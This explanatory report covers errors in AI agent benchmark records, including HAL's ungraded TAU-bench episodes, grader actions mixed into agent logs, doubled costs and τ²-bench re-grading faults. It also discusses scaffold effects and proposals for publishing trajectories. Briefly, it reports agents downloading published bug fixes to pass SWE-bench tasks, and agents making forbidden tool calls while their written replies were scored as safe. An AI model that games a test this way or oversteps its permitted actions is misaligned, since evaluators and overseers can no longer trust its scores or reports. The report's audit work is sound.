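A practical objection to using models to check transcripts is that their judgments need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognizing a specific behavior in a transcript is much easier than completing a long task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. Mohl and colleagues' results support this for some faults but not others. GPT-5.4 found 93% of the tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, but only a quarter of those with an unclear answer format. People can check the judge by labeling a sample of runs and measuring its error rates, though they disagree about difficult cases too.

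In the published cases, judging costs little compared with running the evaluations. UK AISI paid about £30 to search 90 long, failed runs for one type of statement. At that price per run, searching all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 for each type. BenchGuard's audit of 50 BIXBench tasks with five models cost less than $15, but it used only the task files. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an evaluator learns more from closely reading a few logs than from paying for additional runs. They don't test this, and it probably depends on what the evaluator wants to know. More runs reduce the random error in a score, but they can't reveal that half of the tasks are faulty.

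## Errors in the records themselves

Anyone who uses transcripts to check a benchmark assumes that the records describe what the agent did and that the grader examined it. Liu tested this assumption on two public leaderboards, HAL and the one for τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. Liu recalculated scores and costs from the files the two projects had published, without running any agents or calling any models, and compared the results with the official figures. HAL offers 380 encrypted archives of agent runs with a script to decrypt them, and Liu opened the archives for five benchmarks.

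The audit found errors in grading, the lists of agents' actions, costs and the re-grading of old files, and none of these errors produced a number that looked wrong.

### Episodes that never reached the grader

HAL ran nine models on TAU-bench Airline with both the Tool-Calling scaffold, which was built for this benchmark, and its own Generalist scaffold. On the 41 database tasks, the Generalist scored 13 points lower on average, and the gap was much larger for some models. On HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline*, which covers all 50 tasks, o4-mini with high reasoning effort ranks first of 26 entries with Tool-Calling, at 56%, and 24th with the Generalist, at 18%.

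Much of this gap came from how the Generalist ended its conversations:

1. TAU-bench grades an episode, meaning one conversation with a simulated customer, only when it formally ends. As Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) explain in *τ-bench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, this happens when the model playing the customer writes a stop marker. An episode also ends if the agent calls certain tools, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human.
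2. The Generalist runs its own loop. When the agent has finished, it sends the customer one closing message and exits.
3. The customer's model usually doesn't answer this message with the stop marker. No further step follows, so the grader never runs.
4. HAL stores a reward of zero, the same value as for a failed task.

With Tool-Calling, 98% of episodes reached the grader, compared with only 51% for the Generalist. The ungraded episodes had a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so they had not run out of steps.

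Liu graded the remaining episodes by replaying the agent's own tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and applying the benchmark's rule. Across the ten models that HAL had run with the Generalist, accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%. For the nine models with results in both scaffolds, the pooled gap closed:

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
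|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

Tool-Calling still leads for seven of the nine models, and the order changed only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each figure comes from one or two passes through the tasks, so most of the remaining differences could be due to chance. Even o3's 11-point gap is about as large as its standard error.

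The correction also credits some episodes in which the agent may have achieved little. If a task's reference solution only reads the database, the benchmark's database check passes any episode that leaves the data unchanged. The Generalist's gain is roughly 80 of its 613 episodes, and only 23 of those were on tasks that require a change to the database. The agent had made the required change in all 23, so these were solved tasks recorded as failures. The Generalist's accuracy on tasks that require a change rose from 28% to 33%. Liu does not report a separate Tool-Calling figure for these tasks, so it is unclear whether the two scaffolds would also tie on them.

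When Liu checked the replay method on episodes that HAL had graded, it reproduced the recorded reward in 97% of Tool-Calling episodes but only 84% of Generalist episodes. Almost all of the Generalist disagreements were episodes that the original grader passed and the replay failed, so the correction is probably too small. But the corrected scores still include the benchmark's faulty tasks, which make up 24 of the 50 according to HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

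### One episode by hand

Yao and colleagues illustrate TAU-bench with a customer who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. In the example, the current time is 15:00 on May 15.

| Step | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's model | Asks to change the flight |
| 2 | Agent | Looks up reservation JK9O19 |
| 3 | Environment | Basic economy, booked at 18:00 on May 14 |
| 4 | Agent | Explains that this fare allows no changes, and offers to cancel and rebook because the booking is less than 24 hours old |
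| 5 | Customer's model | Asks the agent just to cancel |
| 6 | Agent | Calls `cancel_reservation` for JK9O19 |
| 7 | Environment | Status: cancelled |

The benchmark calculates the reward as

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the one that the reference solution produces, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Otherwise, each is 0. Suppose the reference solution consists of this one cancellation and requires no particular information. Both factors are then 1, and the agent has solved the task.

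Suppose the agent writes, "Your reservation is cancelled." With the Tool-Calling scaffold, the model playing the customer might reply with thanks and the stop marker. The grader then resets the database, replays the reference cancellation, finds the same final state and stores a reward of 1. With the Generalist scaffold, the model playing the customer might ask about a refund after the scaffold has already exited. The grader then does not run, and the reward stays at 0.

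| | Tool-Calling | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Stored reward | 1 | 0 |
| Stored list of actions | Lookup, message, cancellation, message, cancellation | Lookup, message, cancellation, message |
| Tool calls in the model's outputs | Lookup, cancellation | Lookup, cancellation |
| Ending event | Stop marker | None |

Someone who has only the reward would conclude that the Generalist failed. The raw message stream leads to a different conclusion:

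1. The model's outputs contain the same two tool calls in both episodes.
2. The Tool-Calling list has a second cancellation that matches no model output, so the grader must have made it. The Generalist's list has no such extra action, which suggests that the grader never ran.
3. The Generalist's stream also has no stop marker and no call to a tool that ends the episode.
4. Replaying the agent's two calls on a fresh database gives the same final state as the reference solution, so the reward should be 1.

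### The grader's actions in the agent's record

The second cancellation appears because TAU-bench's environment keeps a single list of executed actions. To work out the correct final database, the grader runs the reference actions through the same function the agent used, so the environment adds them to the same list. HAL then stored the whole list as the agent's actions.

Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record's action list contained the complete reference solution. Training a model on these records would mean training it partly on the answer key, and counting the actions in them would overestimate how much the agents did.

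To test the diagnosis, Liu replayed the stored lists and compared the resulting rewards with the recorded ones. The test used records whose reference solution has at least two actions besides those that end an episode. Replaying the full lists reproduced the recorded reward in 70% of cases, and removing the grader's actions raised this to 92%. For example, if an agent did nothing on a task that required a change to the database, the recorded reward is 0, but replaying the full list includes the grader's actions, which make the change and produce the correct database.

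Cutting off the end of each list doesn't reliably remove the extra actions. If a Generalist episode ends with a transfer to a human, the grader runs at that point and the evaluation harness adds the agent's closing message afterward, so the reference actions are in the middle of the list. Liu's first analysis, published in September 2026, missed 73 such episodes because Liu looked for the reference actions only at the end. Liu corrected the figures in early November.

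A more reliable remedy is to record whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader took each action. The environment should record this when it executes the action, because it can be difficult to work out afterward. In the example, the two cancellations are identical, and only the model's outputs show that the agent made just one. The grader could also run its replay in a separate copy of the environment, so that its actions never enter the agent's list.

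### Costs counted twice

HAL logs model calls with a tracing library called Weave. When a call passes through a wrapper library and then through the provider's own client, Weave records two nested entries with the same response and token counts. HAL's cost calculation added up all the entries, so it counted the cost of these calls twice.

Liu checked 134 leaderboard runs, each of which covers a whole benchmark with one agent. For each run, the audit compared two totals:

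multiplier = tokens in all entries / tokens in top-level entries

The multiplier was exactly 2 in 70 runs and exactly 1 in 46. Across the 133 runs with usable data, the reported costs were 36.5% higher than the costs from top-level entries.

Whether a recorded cost was doubled depended on the scaffold and the model's provider, so the error distorted cost comparisons between agents. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs of one scaffold had correct costs, while most runs of the other two were recorded at about twice the true cost.

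For Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort on TAU-bench Airline, HAL lists a cost of $149.98 with Tool-Calling, but the top-level entries add up to $74.99, exactly half that. HAL lists the same model with the Generalist at $140.28. If that figure is not also doubled, Tool-Calling cost about half as much as the Generalist, although the leaderboard shows it as slightly more expensive. Even $74.99 may be too high, because HAL's calculation ignores the discounts that providers give for cached input.

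The error also casts doubt on the HAL paper's finding that the Generalist cost less than specialized scaffolds in 20 of 24 comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues had removed redundant Weave entries before analyzing the transcripts, but the cost calculation still included those entries.

### New grading code on old files

When a benchmark's developers correct the grader, they can regrade saved trajectories instead of paying for new runs. τ²-bench has a command for this. Liu installed four versions of the benchmark side by side and tried different combinations of grading code and task data to find out which changed the scores.

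| Domain | What changed | Effect of re-grading | What users were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Grading code, in release 1.0.1 | Reversed 4 of 136 pairs among 17 submissions | Old and new scores are not comparable |
| Airline | Criteria for 14 of 50 tasks, in release 1.0.0 | Changed 77 of 800 results and moved scores by −7 to +2.5 points | A list of the task fixes |
| Telecom | The rebuilt environment lacked some tools | Lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points | Warnings about individual calls, but no error |

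The banking update worked as its developers had announced. It turned no passes into failures, but Gemini 3 Flash still moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Because even a correct fix can change a ranking, anyone who cites a position needs to know which grader produced it.

Release 1.0.0 came out in March 2026 as τ³-bench, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. *𝜏³-Bench*, an announcement by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says the release corrected wrong expected actions, resolved ambiguities and tightened the grading criteria, in many cases because of outside audits. The new criteria are probably better, but applying them to older airline files reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing a re-graded file with one that has its original score can therefore give the wrong ranking.

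The telecom scores fell because of a fault in the re-grading command:

1. In telecom tasks, the agent and the simulated customer both have tools. τ²-bench can also run an agent in solo mode, without a customer. Sierra compares the two modes to measure how much harder a task becomes when the agent has to collaborate.
2. The re-grading command recognizes solo recordings by the agent's name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command treated them as ordinary conversations.
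3. It rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to one of those tools returned a "not found" message.
4. Since release 1.0.1, the replay continues after such a mismatch and prints only a warning.
5. The final state therefore lacked the changes that these calls had made. In the telecom tasks, as Inspect Evals describes them, an agent succeeds only if the final state matches the desired one.

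One score fell from 99% to 17%. Another file kept its original score. It was recorded by the solo agent that the command does recognize, which supports Liu's explanation. A person watching the output could have noticed the warnings, but a script that collected only the final scores would not have recorded them.

### What the raw logs made possible

Outsiders could not have found HAL's three errors from its derived records, which were a reward, a list of actions and a total cost. They needed the model's outputs to separate the agent's calls from the grader's, and the links between log entries to see which tokens HAL had counted twice. Rerunning HAL's published code would have reproduced the errors.

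In the telecom case, comparing the old and new scores was enough to raise suspicion, but finding the cause required the saved trajectories and the grading code.

A proxy logger would have avoided two of HAL's errors. It records each request at a single point, so nested entries can't cause double counting. The grader's replay makes no model calls, so it would not appear in the proxy's log. But a proxy log doesn't show whether grading took place, so an evaluator also needs a record from the evaluation harness.

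### Checks to publish with a score

Liu proposes that leaderboards publish the graded fraction, the share of episodes that reached the grader. This figure also gives limits for the true score. If N is the number of episodes, G the number graded and P the number passed, accuracy under the benchmark's rule must lie between

P/N and (P + N − G)/N

HAL graded 51% of the Generalist's episodes and recorded 30% of all its episodes as passed, so the limits on its accuracy are 30% and 79%. Leaving out the ungraded episodes would have given an accuracy of 30/51, or 59%, compared with the corrected figure of 43%. The graded episodes were not a representative sample, because the agent passed only about 27% of the ungraded ones.

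Liu recommends calculating costs by adding up only top-level entries, or by counting each response identifier once, and publishing the multiplier. A multiplier of exactly 2 is a clear sign of double counting.

Developers should also label every score with the version of the grading code and task data that produced it. When they re-grade old files, they should publish the results that changed, and the re-grading command should stop if too many replayed tool results differ from the recorded ones. A volunteer has proposed adding a count of mismatches and an optional limit to τ²-bench. In the telecom case, every call to a customer's tool returned an error, so even a high limit would probably have stopped the command.

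Some projects already separate results by benchmark version. τ²-bench published its banking scores from before and after the fix, and since release 2.0.0 its leaderboard has shown the new results on a separate tab. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboards* also separates versions of its benchmark of command-line tasks and requires each submission to use a fixed version. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports how pass rates moved on the 28 tasks that its developers changed for version 2.1.

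Judge models need version labels too. Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* announces a new default judge for the benchmark and a cache that avoids regrading unchanged results. Such a cache is safe only if results are also regraded when the judge or grading prompt changes.

Corrections also have to reach people who already have the data. A notice on a website won't help someone who downloads the archive from another source or copies a score into a paper. Liu therefore suggests placing a machine-readable list of known errors inside each archive that identifies the affected records and gives the rule for correcting them.

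### The maintainers' response

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard. The notice on costs explains the double counting and states that HAL has not yet recalculated the figures. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as lower bounds that are not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. Another notice tells users to remove the reference actions before treating a list of actions as the agent's, and adds that the reference actions may be in the middle of the list.

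As of November 3, HAL had not changed the archives or the published numbers. Its code repository had been archived since July. The developers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom problem was still waiting for approval. There seems to have been no correction since.

### How far two leaderboards support a general claim

Liu expects more errors of this kind elsewhere because the conditions behind them are common. Every interactive benchmark needs a rule for when an episode ends, and a new scaffold may not follow it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say* (2026) lists WebArena, AppWorld, OSWorld and AndroidWorld among the benchmarks that grade the state an agent leaves behind, so their scores also depend on when the grader runs. MedAgentBench grades changes using the requests the agent issued. If a grader's actions got into the record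 of those requests, they could directly change a score.

But we can't estimate from the audit how often such errors occur, because Liu did not choose the leaderboards at random and does not report how many other parts of their software worked correctly. Apart from the doubled costs, the errors all come from TAU-bench and its successor, which share a design. The strongest confirmation covers only HAL, whose maintainers reproduced the results themselves.

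The evidence shows that careful maintenance and open code are not enough to prevent large errors. HAL's team set out to standardize evaluation and remove common bugs, and each faulty step seemed reasonable by itself. For example, adding up every log entry is a natural way to make sure no call is missing. The affected comparisons were mostly between similar agents or between scaffolds. According to Liu, none of the errors changes which generation of models is stronger.

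Outsiders can't repeat this audit on leaderboards that keep their raw logs private, so those leaderboards may have fewer errors or more. Few projects publish even the simplest warning sign, the number of runs that failed or were skipped. Liu cites an audit of 50 repositories in which none reported it. A better estimate of how common errors are would require auditors to pick leaderboards at random, apply the same checks to each and report correct results as well as errors.

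## Publishing the scaffold, the trajectories or both

Liu could find HAL's errors because the project had published its trajectories. A scaffold's code and settings would be easier to publish than trajectories because they take up little space and usually contain no test answers. Anyone with them could rerun the evaluation and record every model call. If the reruns matched the original runs, nobody would need the original records.

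### The case for disclosing the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that scores on long agent tasks are not valid for comparing models unless readers know which scaffold produced them. They write B(M, H) for the score of model M with scaffold H and define two variances:

HV(M) = Var_H[B(M, H)]

MV(H) = Var_M[B(M, H)]

HV measures how much one model's score changes between scaffolds, and MV measures how much scores differ between models that share a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for models of similar capability on long tasks, HV is often at least as large as MV.

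They also split the variance over all combinations into three parts. One comes from differences between the models' average scores and another from differences between the scaffolds' averages. The rest is the interaction, which arises when a scaffold helps one model more than another. If the interaction is large, the ranking of models can change with the scaffold.

Their main example is SWE-bench Pro. With SEAL, the benchmark's standard scaffold, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a range of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. These figures come from a leaderboard page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents.

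The comparison favors the thesis because it includes only the top six models, whose scores are bound to be close. Weaker models would have widened the 4.9-point range without changing the 9.5-point gap. Claude Code also comes from Claude's developer, so other models might gain less from it.

The gaps between scaffolds are larger in HAL's scores on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with HAL's Generalist. But on TAU-bench Airline, much of the Generalist's deficit came from episodes that were never graded, so someone would have to check the run records before attributing the SWE-bench gap to the scaffold.

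Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark submission include a "Harness Card" describing the scaffold's limits, tools, context rules (such as maximum length and compaction method), retry rules, logging, output checks and permissions. Evaluators would then either use one scaffold for all models or test every model with several.

### The controlled experiment

To test the thesis, Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold kept the full history and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarized older steps, offered fewer tools and retried after failures. The full one added self-checks, loop detection and a way to return to earlier states. Each score is the average of two runs.

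| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average HV is 7.8 times the average MV. The scaffold accounts for about 88% of the variance among the nine scores, the interaction between scaffold and model for 9%, and the model for 3%.

The study's design made a high ratio likely. Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard, which tends to keep MV small. They also deliberately left useful features out of the minimal scaffold, and excluding that scaffold lowers the ratio to 3.3. They count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

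In all nine cells, the two runs differ by at most one point. This is surprisingly consistent, because the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on the full benchmark implies an average difference of about four points between two runs of 100 tasks. Two runs per cell may therefore not show how much these scores vary by chance.

### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Three studies from October 2026 compared more models. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models with five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks, including 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, using four models for the larger of the study's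 two task sets.

| Study | Models × scaffolds | Average HV / average MV |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 7.8 |
| Wang, Zhao and Ding | 5 × 5 | 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the type of task |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 × 4 | 0.12 |
| Liu and Han, larger task set | 4 × 3 | 0.06 |

The last two ratios can be calculated from the studies' published scores. In all three newer studies, changing the model affected scores more than changing the scaffold did.

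Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. On Terminal-Bench 4, the weakest model scored 3% to 10% and the strongest 49% to 60%. Counting only the three strongest models raises the ratio from 0.12 to 0.58. Wang, Zhao and Ding's highest ratio, for questions about long patient histories, rises from 0.64 to 1.45 when they count only three of their five models. The thesis can therefore hold for models of similar ability, as Zhang and colleagues specify, but selecting models with similar scores itself makes that result much more likely. The data do not support the broader claim that scaffolds usually matter more than models.

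Wang, Zhao and Ding also separated out the effect of chance. On average across their four task types, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

Liu and Han asked whether changing the scaffold alters more results than running the same one again. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold and rerunning the same one each altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. On the larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds. But with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. The deficit was associated with responses cut off at the output limit, which OpenCode did not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

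Such interactions can decide which of two models scores higher. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra by 7.9 points with OpenHands but trailed it by 30.2 points with Pi. The lead amounts to five tasks with one scored run each, so it could be chance, but the deficit amounts to 19 tasks.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show why adding tasks does not solve this problem. They estimate how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability is

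R = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/t + σ²_MS/s + σ²_e/(t·s))

Here σ²_M is the variance from lasting differences between models. The σ²_MT term comes from models doing better on particular tasks, σ²_MS from models doing better with particular scaffolds, and σ²_e from everything else. Adding tasks shrinks the σ²_MT and σ²_e terms but leaves σ²_MS/s unchanged.

For the nine benchmarks on HAL, most of which have only two scaffolds, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Adding similar tasks, even an unlimited number, would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. HAL's airline data include the ungraded episodes, so some of the apparent scaffold effect on that benchmark may be due to grading error.

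There is good reason to disclose the scaffold even if models usually matter more, because a reader who doesn't know the scaffold can't tell what a score describes.

### What the code cannot reproduce

Even complete disclosure would not let someone recreate a particular run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models with two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations. Scores varied even at a temperature of 0, where the model should always choose the most probable token, because the software and hardware that run the model introduce small numerical differences.

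Two runs of the same task usually diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens about a class in the web framework Django. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file at an assumed location and later put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. The model, scaffold, settings and task were identical, but the two runs had different contexts from the second model call onward.

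Reruns can still show how an agent performs on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ²

runs of the benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

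Rerunning a published scaffold can't show whether the agent looked up an answer or lost an instruction in the run behind the published score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.3% on 15 TAU-bench tasks and 86.7% when rerun with identical settings. That is a difference of two tasks, and finding out what changed would require the trajectories from both runs.

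The original software and model may also no longer be available. During Liu and Han's study, Claude Code went through several releases, and DeepSeek replaced one of the models with a new version. The model named in the scaffold's settings may not have processed every input. In four tasks of Li, Zhou and colleagues' study, DeepSeek's service passed image inputs for DeepSeek V4 Pro to another model.

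#### Rules that took effect in only some runs

In Wang, Zhao and Ding's study, scaffolds summarized the conversation in only 2% to 5% of runs, so a reader would learn little about most of the runs from knowing that compaction was turned on.

A rule can also affect one model much more than others. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failing action. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' study, this ended 55 runs, including 48 in which Kimi K3 had repeated an edit call without the required content. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. A reader could find both behaviors in the code, but could not tell from it how often they affected runs.

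Liu and Han found an even larger effect when they gave agents web access in early runs. In 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix for the bug from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked network access. From the settings alone, a reader would have known that the agents had web access, but not that they used it to download the fix.

#### What trajectories leave out

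Trajectories do not show how a run would have gone with different settings. When Bjarnason and colleagues changed the temperature for DeepSWE-preview from 1.0 to 0, its score with one scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Outsiders can run such tests if they have the scaffold's code and the code that connects it to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal version of this connecting code and 73.4% with a complete one.

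### Rollout cards

Masters and colleagues propose publishing a run's record together with the rule used to score it, a bundle they call a rollout card. They began by auditing how existing software handles failed runs.

In April 2026, Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 popular repositories for evaluating or training models and agents. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. The audit has 51 entries because one repository handles failures in two ways. In 31 entries, the software dropped failures without a visible count. In 11, it silently included them in the score, and in 9 it logged them elsewhere. They selected the repositories by category, not at random, so the result describes widely used software and not agent research as a whole.

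The number of missing patches can change the gap between two agents' scores. SWE-agent and Agentless used the same version of GPT-4o in two submissions to SWE-bench Verified, but SWE-agent produced no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks and Agentless produced none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures, and by 13.3 if the score covers only submitted patches.

A rollout card contains:

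- the record of each run, with the task, messages, model outputs, tool calls, results, files, timing and any failures;
- the scoring rules behind each published number, with their versions;
- a "drops manifest" for each number, which lists what the calculation left out, such as excluded runs or fields it never read;
- the conditions of release, including what the publisher withheld and why.

For example, a score based only on final answers would have a manifest stating that it ignored how long each action took. Someone studying speed would then know to go back to the full record.

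#### The re-grading test

Masters and colleagues applied different scoring rules to the same saved outputs:

| Saved material | Scoring rules compared | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, science questions | Ways of extracting the answer | 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp, web research | Fixed rules or a judge model | 4.2 points |
| TAU-bench, customer service | Final database or the tool calls themselves | 16.9 points |
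| MLE-Bench, machine learning competitions | Better than the median or good enough for a gold medal | 20.9 points |

The largest change, on MLE-Bench, is the easiest to explain. There, 34.2% of entries passed under the median rule and 13.3% under the gold-medal rule, and both figures can be correct because the rules measure different things. The TAU-bench result is more troubling because both of its rules are supposed to measure whether the agent completed the task, yet switching between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

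Saved records also let researchers answer questions that the original team didn't ask. In data from GAP, a benchmark of tool safety, Masters and colleagues found 4,855 runs whose written response counted as safe. In 1,002 of them, the agent had also made a forbidden tool call.

### Scoring errors and context errors

Re-grading can correct faulty scoring, but it can't repair a run in which the model lacked information it needed. In the invented run where compaction removed the rule about the vendor folder, a strict grader would fail the agent's edit and a lenient one might pass it, but readers couldn't tell from either score that the rule was missing.

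Rollout cards mainly address scoring errors. Their records include messages and tool results but don't have to include the full text of every request, so a valid card for this run may or may not reveal the missing rule. Adding the full text of the requests would let a card cover both kinds of error.

| Question about a published score | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Would the agent get a similar score again? | The scaffold's code and settings, and access to the same model |
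| Did crashed runs count as failures? | The run records and the scoring rule |
| Had the model read the instruction it violated? | The full request for each model call |
| Why was the instruction missing? | The requests and the scaffold's code or event log |

### Reasons for withholding records

#### Contaminated tests

A successful trajectory often contains the solution to its task. Future models may learn the answer if the trajectory ends up in their training data, and an agent with a search tool may find it during a test. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) therefore proposes recording, for each tested configuration, whether answers could have reached it through training data, search or both.

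Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types of contamination and conclude that a private test set prevents only the most direct one. In another type, the agent obtains the answer during the run, and evaluators have to report this with the score. They need the trajectory to find out whether it happened, so the risk of contamination is also a reason to keep good records.

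HAL encrypts its archives as a compromise. This keeps the plain text away from search engines and programs that collect training data, but a person or a capable agent can still run the published decryption script.

Evaluators can also wait to publish trajectories until they retire the tasks. *ClawProBench* (2026) recommends delaying the release of some test scenarios or rotating them. Delaying release protects current tests better than encryption with a public key, but outsiders can't check the scores in the meantime.

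#### Private data

Benchmarks with invented customers contain little personal information, but their logs may include passwords, access keys and details of the evaluator's systems. *ClawProBench* uses synthetic tasks, but its release plan still calls for removing credentials and operational identifiers.

If a redaction removes a paragraph from a request without leaving a trace, a reader may conclude that the model never received that paragraph. A marker in its place, giving the length of the removed text, would prevent this. Masters and colleagues' cards state whether a release is complete, redacted, restricted to approved users, or limited to a derived summary or to metadata.

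Restricted access suits records that would be useless after redaction, such as those where the agent was working on the private text itself. Approved auditors can then read the full requests, but everyone else has to trust their findings. The publisher can make those findings easier to trust by releasing a cryptographic hash of the files with the score, so that an auditor can later confirm the files haven't changed.

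#### Trade secrets

Zhang and colleagues point out that companies compete on their scaffolds. A full request contains the system prompt and tool definitions, so publishing trajectories can expose part of a scaffold whose code is secret. This also helps outside evaluators, who can't publish Claude Code's source code, for example, but can record its requests with a proxy. These records would still be incomplete, because providers withhold much of their models' reasoning.

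#### Storage

Storage is the weakest of the four reasons. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs used 25.6 billion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is about 100 gigabytes before compression, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Replacing lost records costs much more than storing them, since HAL's runs cost about $40,000.

### Who publishes trajectories

Several major leaderboards now release at least some records. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues listed SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench among those that had begun publishing logs with their results. HAL's encrypted archives were still available in November, and τ²-bench publishes the files that Liu re-graded. OctoBench leaves out its full raw traces by default.

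Public logs do not always cover a whole leaderboard. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) used Terminal-Bench 2.0 logs to compare scaffolds and found, for example, that GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex CLI. A rough check matched logs to only 55 of the 142 visible leaderboard entries. Logs can also lack the detail needed to show what a model saw. According to Masters and colleagues, most public releases of agent data preserve only the final outputs.

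Some researchers publish both the scaffold setup and the records. Li, Zhou and colleagues released all 6,204 scored trajectories, the evaluation code and the code that connects their scaffolds to the benchmarks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) came with configurations and raw logs. It found that changing the scaffold shifted the pass rate by at most 8 points but changed token costs up to 40-fold. Outsiders can use the logs to check both figures.

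As of late 2026, there seems to be no survey of what AI companies release with the scores they announce for new models. If a company publishes neither its scaffold nor its trajectories, outsiders can test the model with their own scaffold, but they can't check how the company obtained its score.
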